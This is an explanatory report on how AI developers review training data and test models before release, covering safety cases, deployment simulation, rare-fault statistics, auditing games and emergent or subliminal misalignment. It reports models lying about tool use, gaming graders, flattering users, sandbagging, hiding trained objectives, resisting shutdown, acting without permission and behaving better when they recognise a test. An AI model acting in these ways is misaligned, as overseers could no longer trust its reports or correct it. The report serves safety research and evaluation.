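| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold | No, unless capability rises unexpectedly |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Capability and usage thresholds; regular Risk Reports | No, though Anthropic plans to search its development logs for unsuitable data |
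| Google DeepMind's framework | An alert threshold for a dangerous capability | No |
| EU Safety and Security chapter | A new model; a material change in capabilities or propensities; six-monthly updates for top models | Not by itself, but its effect can be |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act is similar | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Only if the developer counts it as a substantial modification |

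### Launches and routine updates

System cards mostly accompany launches. In an essay quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, described them as published "with each major launch." A launch has a date and a new name and draws reviewers' attention, whereas a routine update changes a model people already use and may keep its name.

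A model's behavior can change a lot between launches. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024. By May 2025 the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, including the April version that flattered users. That spring, the system card described a model that behaved differently from the one in ChatGPT.

Developers can choose to document an update, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card. No capability threshold required that addendum, which followed public concern over users in distress.

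### Safety cases before training continues

These rules mostly don't restrict training itself unless a model is already dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI moved the review earlier. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended, a decision it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 28 September it published guidelines for doing this routinely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

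*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, where the developer has to make the argument. A capability threshold, by contrast, requires action only after a test finds a problem. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

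The guidelines call for automated and manual reviews of training datasets, and for tuning graders so that a model loses reward when it exploits a flaw in its training environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide what it is doing. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that if a model turns out to be misaligned (acting against its developers' intentions), the company should be able to identify easily where it has used that model to generate data or grade other models. Such a record would have helped OpenAI trace the goblin habit before it reached GPT-5.5.

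The approval procedure is stricter than anything known about the choice of user data. A report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how it works:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
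4. If a new problem undermines the case later, the company starts a plan to pause the affected runs.

The same report adds that the leaders of a run are accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. For serious incidents, OpenAI also wants researchers to look for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one element of training and compare the results. Its account of the GPT-4o update does not mention this step.

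The guidelines would miss some data taken from deployment. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to conversations that a developer uses purely as examples to imitate. The dataset reviews also mainly target reward hacks and other misbehaviour by agents, so a reviewer checking whether a model can cheat a coding test is unlikely to ask whether people seeking emotional support supply half the ratings. If OpenAI added user ratings to a frontier run, the safety case should cover them, but a smaller update to an older chatbot might not count as a frontier run.

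OpenAI has put at least part of this into practice. In September it said it was implementing the recommendations internally. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The evidence so far comes mostly from OpenAI itself. That may improve, because OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, whose access can include training data, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

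### The case for capability triggers, and what they miss

Capability triggers are well justified because a test for a dangerous ability works regardless of where the model learned it, so nobody has to guess in advance which data are dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it matters little whether it learned this from web pages or from scientists' conversations. The thresholds also direct scarce reviewers to the worst outcomes, whereas fully reviewing every new batch of data would mean several reviews a day for Composer.

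These triggers still depend on someone declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that under Anthropic's older policy, this declaration could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make it. Removing the automatic consequences weakens that incentive but also makes the trigger less binding.

The larger problem is that slow changes in character or honesty may never cross a capability threshold. A model can become more flattering, or less likely to admit mistakes, without gaining any dangerous skill. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves even persuasion risks to the Model Spec and other policies outside the framework. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but it concerns a model's power to change beliefs in high-stakes settings, which is different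 from a habit of agreeing with people. At GPT-4o's scale in spring 2025, an update that worsened the advice given to one weekly user in a thousand would have affected about 500,000 people.

Companies can act on changes in a model's behavior without a set threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is strong evidence that problems other than dangerous capabilities can stop a release. But GPT-6.1 Astra was a new flagship model and went through launch testing. If the same decline had been spread over a dozen updates to a model already in service, each update could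 have looked acceptable.

Developers could reasonably keep capability thresholds for severe harm and also compare a model's honesty and character every few months with those of the last fully reviewed version. The EU chapter's six-monthly updates and Anthropic's Risk Reports already provide the schedule. Neither guarantees that anyone will measure flattery, so the developer would have to choose how to measure it before the training data changed the model.

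## Can testing a model's behaviour replace a review of its training data?

Most triggers in company frameworks and laws lead to tests of the finished model, and hardly any lead to an examination of its training data. There is a serious argument for relying on tests alone. Apart from the privacy of the people in it, a dataset harms nobody until a model trained on it gives someone a bad answer, so a developer who checks the answers is checking what matters. Testing also works whatever caused the behaviour. Nobody has a list of every chatbot answer that a web crawl picks up, but any developer can still test the resulting model. GPT-5.5 picked up its goblin habit from examples that OpenAI had not traced, and the company found the habit by looking at outputs.

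OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and its remedy was to add one after users had complained. This seems to support the view that testing can replace a review of training data. But to replace it, tests have to catch problems before users do, including problems that nobody has named yet.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The best evidence that testing a model's behaviour can replace a review of its training data comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Ordinary safety tests mostly use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so they show how a model performs on hard cases but not how often users will get a bad answer.

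Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler lets OpenAI use her chats. OpenAI removes identifying details and deletes the old model's reply to her request for a firmer letter, along with everything after it. The candidate model then writes a new reply. OpenAI does this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (here GPT-5 Thinking) checks each one for 20 known kinds. The share of replies showing a given kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. OpenAI later runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

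The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. For the earlier models, the researchers worked backwards from known results. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March, before the launch. After the launch they improved the simulation, registered revised forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes a day later. OpenAI therefore made the revised forecasts without having seen the results, but not before release.

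These are some of the revised forecasts, as faults per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

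The first row shows the method's best result, in which the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. A forecast like that, made before launch, would be a good reason to delay a model, and nobody would have to read any training data to act on it.

The largest error, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to running the simulation on different software from the live service. They estimate that with a perfect match the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and say they have since fixed the mismatch. The forecast for emotional reliance was closer, but it concerns a harm more like what went wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI's simulation predicted a slight fall,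 and the rate instead rose two and a half times.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a much smaller typical error across all the releases, with a median of 1.5-fold. An error of that size on a forecast of 10 faults per 100,000 replies would mean an actual rate of about 7 or 15. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

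For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better than that assumption on faults whose rate changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The original March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before release, did not beat either that assumption or the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin.

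The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of training. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive things than people who don't. The replayed conversations also come from the pool that OpenAI may train on. If a candidate model has already trained on a conversation, it may reply better to that conversation than to new ones, so the developer has to know which conversations went into training before it can trust the result.

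Each simulation covers one reply, after a conversation that the old model helped to write. It might therefore miss a habit that builds up over many of the new model's own replies, although the researchers' early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Agents are even harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that change. The team used a second model to imitate the results of tool calls. After they gave this second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, another model mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

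This kind of test needs a company's records, whereas one attraction of testing is that outsiders can do it without them. Outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. When the researchers substituted WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation picked the better of two models 64% of the time.

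### The odds of catching a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of replies, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears in 1 of 10,000 replies, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of Cursor's sessions has the same chance of seeing an equally rare fault. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests. Yet a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce the fault 10,000 times daily.

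| How often the fault occurs | Seen in 1,000 tests | Seen in 30,000 tests | Seen in 1 million tests | Faults a day at 100 million replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 10% | 10 |

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it says the method complements adversarial testing rather than replacing it.

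These odds are optimistic because they assume that someone recognises the fault on sight. Suppose a grader catches every bad reply but also wrongly flags 1 sound reply in 1,000. Among a million replies with a 1-in-10,000 fault, it would flag about 1,000 sound replies along with the 100 bad ones, and a person would have to sort the bad from the sound. Detecting that a fault has become more common takes more tests than seeing it once. If new training data doubled a fault's rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 replies, a developer would need about 235,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

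A test that asks each question once can make a model look much safer than it is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

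Their remedy is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration. The estimated chance of harm is

(1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] · *h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to an answer *x*ᵢ, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Say the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe one gives it once in 10. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts for 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, from 500 samples instead of tens of thousands. In tests the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it worked for sycophancy and invented facts as well as for harmful requests.

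In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test question is to produce a given behaviour. They use the highest probabilities to forecast how the model will behave on up to 1,000 times as many questions.

Both techniques require someone to specify the harm first, and Angell and colleagues' technique also requires a question that might provoke it. They found that ordinary rewording of a question could change the odds of harm by several orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore manage the rarity of a fault they have already specified, but to find one that nobody has specified, they have to collect a great many replies and hope that an audit reveals something odd.

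In OpenAI's one good result of this kind, researchers found in retrospect that their automated audit would have flagged calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. They call this limited evidence because it is one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new faults more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. At 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur more than 2,800 times. Ordinary flattery was not among the 20 known categories. The nearest were emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, so catching a repeat of April 2025 might have depended on the audit.

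### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may behave differently when it is tested, a problem that doesn't arise when reviewing a dataset. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model's reasoning included references to being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Replaying real conversations greatly reduces this problem for chat, which may be a more lasting benefit than the forecasts.

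It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, three open-weight models with visible reasoning all took unsafe actions less often in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% with such a mention and 39% without. If that holds for other models, tests in simulation will make them look safer than they are. But awareness of a test did not consistently determine what a model did. In one episode, the reasoning included remarks that this was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but the model still poured the substance.

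Such a correlation could also arise because more blatantly dangerous tasks look more like tests and are easier to refuse. Experiments that intervene on the reasoning are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews them. In one, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Training may also make a model behave better in tests without the model mentioning the test in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss this.

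*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that if a model's behaviour depends on whether the setting looks like a test, a safety claim should cover only the conditions in which it was measured. The paper's example is work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. That awareness could explain some of the improvement. Similarly, a developer that retrains a model on users' reactions and then sees better test results can't tell from those results alone whether the model has improved everywhere or only in settings that look like tests.

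### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

Auditing games measure how well investigators can find a flaw in a model without being told what it is. One group trains the model to have the flaw, and another tries to identify it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to keep that objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

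Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal activations and search its training data by meaning rather than exact words. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early guess. To counter this, Anthropic pooled the findings of many parallel attempts, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that the data search and the tools for reading the model's internals were "key to winning".

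This is the most direct evidence that access to training data adds something to testing, though it comes from one artificial flaw in one model. Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent and to measure its performance, so the success rates may be too high. A second agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, told flawed models from sound ones in 88% of runs. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours.

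Testing has done well against flaws that a model doesn't hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. Concealment makes the task harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the models underperformed on purpose, and the auditors, acting as outside evaluators, could not see the training datasets or compare a model with the original it came from. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough on its own to identify the sandbaggers. No team had the data, so the game doesn't show how much it would have helped.

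In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison so far, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. The agent could make up to ten guesses for each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings of text for the target model to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading or altering the model's internals did worse, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models falsely reported faults. None of the tools searched the training data.

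Several of the 14 behaviours resemble what training on user approval could produce. The agent reliably found flattery by chatting, because the flattering models flattered everyone. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to find, and the agent with ordinary chat found it in only 17 of 64 runs. That rose to 41 runs when the agent could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. However, it did worse on other behaviours with the same summaries.

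Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting. When it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic because the training examples had been full of such people. The tool was effective because it leaked part of the training data, which a reviewer with access could have read directly.

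Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were much easier to investigate than models trained on example conversations, which are closer to usage data. For the conversation-trained models that then had the strongest training against confessing, the investigator's success rate averaged 22.2% across the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they deliberately implanted each behaviour with a narrow set of examples, and that a tendency spread thinly through training may be harder to find. But ordinary developers don't usually train their models to hide flaws, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better.

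### From a bad result to its cause

Testing can replace a data review when deciding whether to release a model, provided the developer knows which harm it is worried about, has a grader that recognises that harm and can run enough realistic conversations. The forecast for false statements about tools is an example. A reviewer could not have produced a number like that by reading the training data, and a record of where the data came from would have added little to the decision.

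Behavioural tests are less useful for fixing a model, because a test result doesn't identify the cause of a fault. Among the GPT-5 models, the rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts in those weeks. A rise in a fault after a release may therefore come from the training data, a new prompt or a change in what people ask.

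A developer can look for the cause with ablations, but leaving out each of ten data sources in turn takes ten extra training runs. If two sources teach the same habit, removing either one may change little, and the developer would have to try the 45 possible pairs as well. These runs are expensive for a large model, and the method works only if the developer can separate the data by source. A developer that can't find the cause can still go back to an older version or add an instruction that suppresses the behaviour, but the next model may learn the same habit from the same data.

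Reviewing the training data can also help testers decide where to look, which greatly reduces the number of tests they need. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 replies, but only in conversations with people in distress, who receive 2% of all replies. The rate among those people is 1 in 200. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, testers would need about 30,000 conversations sampled at random, but only about 600 if they sampled conversations with people in distress. In the earlier example, two reasonable filters left a set of rated conversations in which half came from people seeking emotional support. Reviewers could have found this by counting, without predicting how the data would affect the model, and testers could then have started with that group.

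## Can reviewers tell from a dataset how it will change a model?

Reviewers cannot easily predict what a model will learn from a dataset, because training often has side effects, or changes in behaviour outside the subject matter of the data. Even if no one would object to any answer in a dataset, training on it can change how a model responds to unrelated questions.

### Insecure code and lists of numbers

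In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also gave dangerous advice and argued that AI should rule over people. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

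The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to say the code was for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's answers contained identical code in both datasets, so a reviewer who read only those answers could not have told which dataset would cause the harm.

A careful reader could object to the insecure code, but the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had no such visible clue. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, students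 trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The trait passed on only when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from base models that shared their starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why, and a simplified version is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether the student moves towards the teacher or away from it:

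Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so when the student and teacher start from the same weights, copying the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from it and usually moves it closer. This guarantee doesn't hold if they start from different weights, because the student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

Deployment-derived data may meet this condition quite often, because the developer's own earlier model wrote much of every chat. If a developer builds two versions on the same base model, as OpenAI appears to have done with its GPT-4o updates, and trains the newer version on the older one's approved answers, a trait of the older version could pass on through unrelated text, such as letters about boilers. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this happens on a noticeable scale.

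### The search for ordinary-looking data

Until recently, researchers had fewer than 100 examples of datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search. They chose eight target behaviours, including recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown, answering as if from the nineteenth century and favouring academic careers. For each, they looked for datasets that produced the behaviour, resembled ordinary post-training data and gave a reader no reason to expect the result.

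Their largest search used an evolutionary method. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 200 short descriptions of datasets, half on everyday subjects such as personal finance and half meant to produce the behaviour indirectly. Another model turned each description into sets of about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on every set, measured how often it then showed the behaviour, and had a model judge how innocent the data looked. They kept the best descriptions, made small changes to them and repeated the process for 40 generations, training on about 190,000 datasets in all.

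The remaining candidates came from rewriting or selecting existing data. In one method, a model instructed to have the target trait answered ordinary questions, and the researchers deleted every answer that hinted at the trait. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite real answers so that training on them would produce the behaviour.

The methods together produced 9,119 candidates. A search like this can exploit flaws in its own judges, so Ye and colleagues re-scored the results with stronger models that the search had never used, and kept 6,575 datasets, or 72%. One of these contains exchanges about thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and the architects of the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, the small model encouraged self-harm, at least to some degree, in 5 of 80 test answers.

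The effects also appeared in models other than the one used in the search. When the researchers trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets produced the behaviour in all five, and 82% did so in Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times larger. More than 90% produced it in models from the separate Llama family. Unlike the lists of numbers, ordinary prose can evidently transfer a side effect between models that don't share a base.

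The total of 6,575 should be discounted somewhat, because the effects are often small and Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data pushed some behaviours above their original threshold. They adopted a stricter rule for a later version of the collection, but when they retrained the small model on 540 datasets from that version, only 66% passed the rule again.

The number also doesn't show how common such data are, because the researchers searched for them. Models wrote or selected the examples, and the study doesn't present any of them as coming from a developer's users. A real training run would also mix 150 examples with much other material, which might weaken or cancel their effect. The study shows that a deliberate search can find a lot of innocent-looking data with bad effects. Hostile users can also plant behaviour in a model through the feedback they give.

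### What 21 researchers could predict

Ye and colleagues then tested whether people could foresee these effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and chose 64 datasets, eight for each of eight behaviours. Each participant read eight of the datasets, plus one with an obvious effect as an attention check, and picked one of the behaviours for each. Four people failed the check, leaving 21 participants and 168 predictions.

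The researchers were right in 63% of trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chance is that high because Ye and colleagues changed the answer key after the study, once they discovered that many datasets caused more than one behaviour. The new key accepts any behaviour that a dataset produced, while the original accepted only the intended one.

| Who answered | Correct under the original key | Correct under the new key |
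|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Someone who always answers "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | At least 67% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The second row follows from the study's figures. Training on 43 of the 64 datasets made the small model resist shutdown, so a participant who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have beaten the average researcher under the new key. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained most of its extra credit from this answer. The original key is therefore the more informative test. Under it, the researchers beat chance by only eight points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over them is wider than the headline figures suggest.

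The researchers' result wasn't due to carelessness. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some idea when they were guessing. But they saw only ten examples from each dataset unless they asked for more, which they did in 35% of trials. The model auditors received every dataset in full. People with a day per dataset might have done better.

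The scores also depend on which datasets are chosen. Ye and colleagues used the predictions of three model auditors to separate easy cases from hard ones, and included equal numbers of each. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets whose effect all three auditors had identified, but only 5 points above chance on those all three had missed. They were also less accurate on data that looked more natural. A company's usage data would look natural throughout, but nobody would have selected it because its effect was hard to predict.

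The task was easier than real review in another respect, because participants knew that every dataset had an effect and were given eight options. Ye and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a harder version, in which it listed up to four likely effects without being given options. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the collection and partly matched it for another 37%.

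### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that some of the training for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues, who cite the case as a reason for their work, say Anthropic discovered the problem after deployment.

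Anthropic chose the purpose of this training, and no source says that the data came from users. The case is relevant to usage data because it shows how much a review of chosen objectives can miss. A reviewer would probably have approved "business skills" or "resist scammers" as a goal, and might have found only competent bargaining in the examples. One can guess in hindsight that learning to negotiate hard also taught the model to conceal things, but Anthropic does not explain what caused the dishonesty.

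Removing the training made the model worse at business. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 did not show the misaligned behaviour of Opus 4.7, but it made less money because it fell for scams more often and struck worse deals with other agents. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business ability without the dishonesty.

The size of the original effect is unknown. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's measures, but the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the business training. Anthropic found the link because it investigates how different training environments affect alignment. It could do this because the business training was a separate, named component. If a habit came from a general pool of user conversations, reviewers would have no such component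 to examine or remove.

### Screening with the help of models

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers suggests that developers should let models read the data. But *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models do badly on the question developers face, which is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would raise a given kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, by a meaningful amount. The test has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

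Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by how often they rated a case that went wrong as riskier than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. The frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a probability. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

These results are consistent with the 86% because the tasks differ. In the study by Ye and colleagues, every dataset had an effect and the model had to identify which one. Here most cases had no meaningful effect, and the model had to identify the exceptions. A reviewer of usage data faces the second problem, usually without a list of suspected effects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, likewise report that neither frontier models nor human annotators can effectively identify such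 signals in training data.

A more structured method did much better. Chen and colleagues had a model search the whole dataset for corrupting patterns and write a short report. A second step rated how strongly the data pushed towards the behaviour in question and how broadly towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour emerges after training in general and how prone the model already was to it. The method scored 0.80 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test.

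A forecaster of that quality can help reviewers decide which data to examine, but it can't approve data by itself. About 22% of cases in the original test set went wrong. If the method is equally accurate on good and bad cases, then out of 100 cases it would flag 15 of the 22 bad ones, miss the other seven, and wrongly flag about 24 good ones.

The formula might also miss the kind of data that Ye and colleagues produced, because it relied almost entirely on the rating for general misbehaviour. That works when a dataset contains recognisably bad answers, as many of Chen and colleagues' did, but a collection of cooking and printer questions contains little misbehaviour to rate.

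Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean UltraChat, a public collection of model-written conversations. They took 1,000 examples that had passed OpenAI's content filter, removed those that their method flagged, and trained four models on the rest. On multiple-choice tests, the models picked up less misbehaviour than when trained on all the examples. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, and in open-ended conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

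All of these experiments trained models to imitate examples. When developers train with a reward signal, the model writes its own answers as it learns, so much of the relevant data doesn't exist until training begins, though reviewers can examine it then. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning they were, and researchers read summaries and related records. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model's reasoning included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task, so a reviewer reading 1,000 episodes at random would have expected to find about one.

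### A small trial run

A developer can also fine-tune one copy of a model on a sample of the new data and several others on ordinary data, then run the same behavioural tests on all of them and compare the results. For their stricter rule, Ye and colleagues trained 40 comparison models on random samples of ordinary data. They counted a dataset only if its effect exceeded the average of those models by three standard deviations, a measure of how much the models varied. Without such a comparison, a developer could attribute to the new data a change that any fine-tuning would cause.

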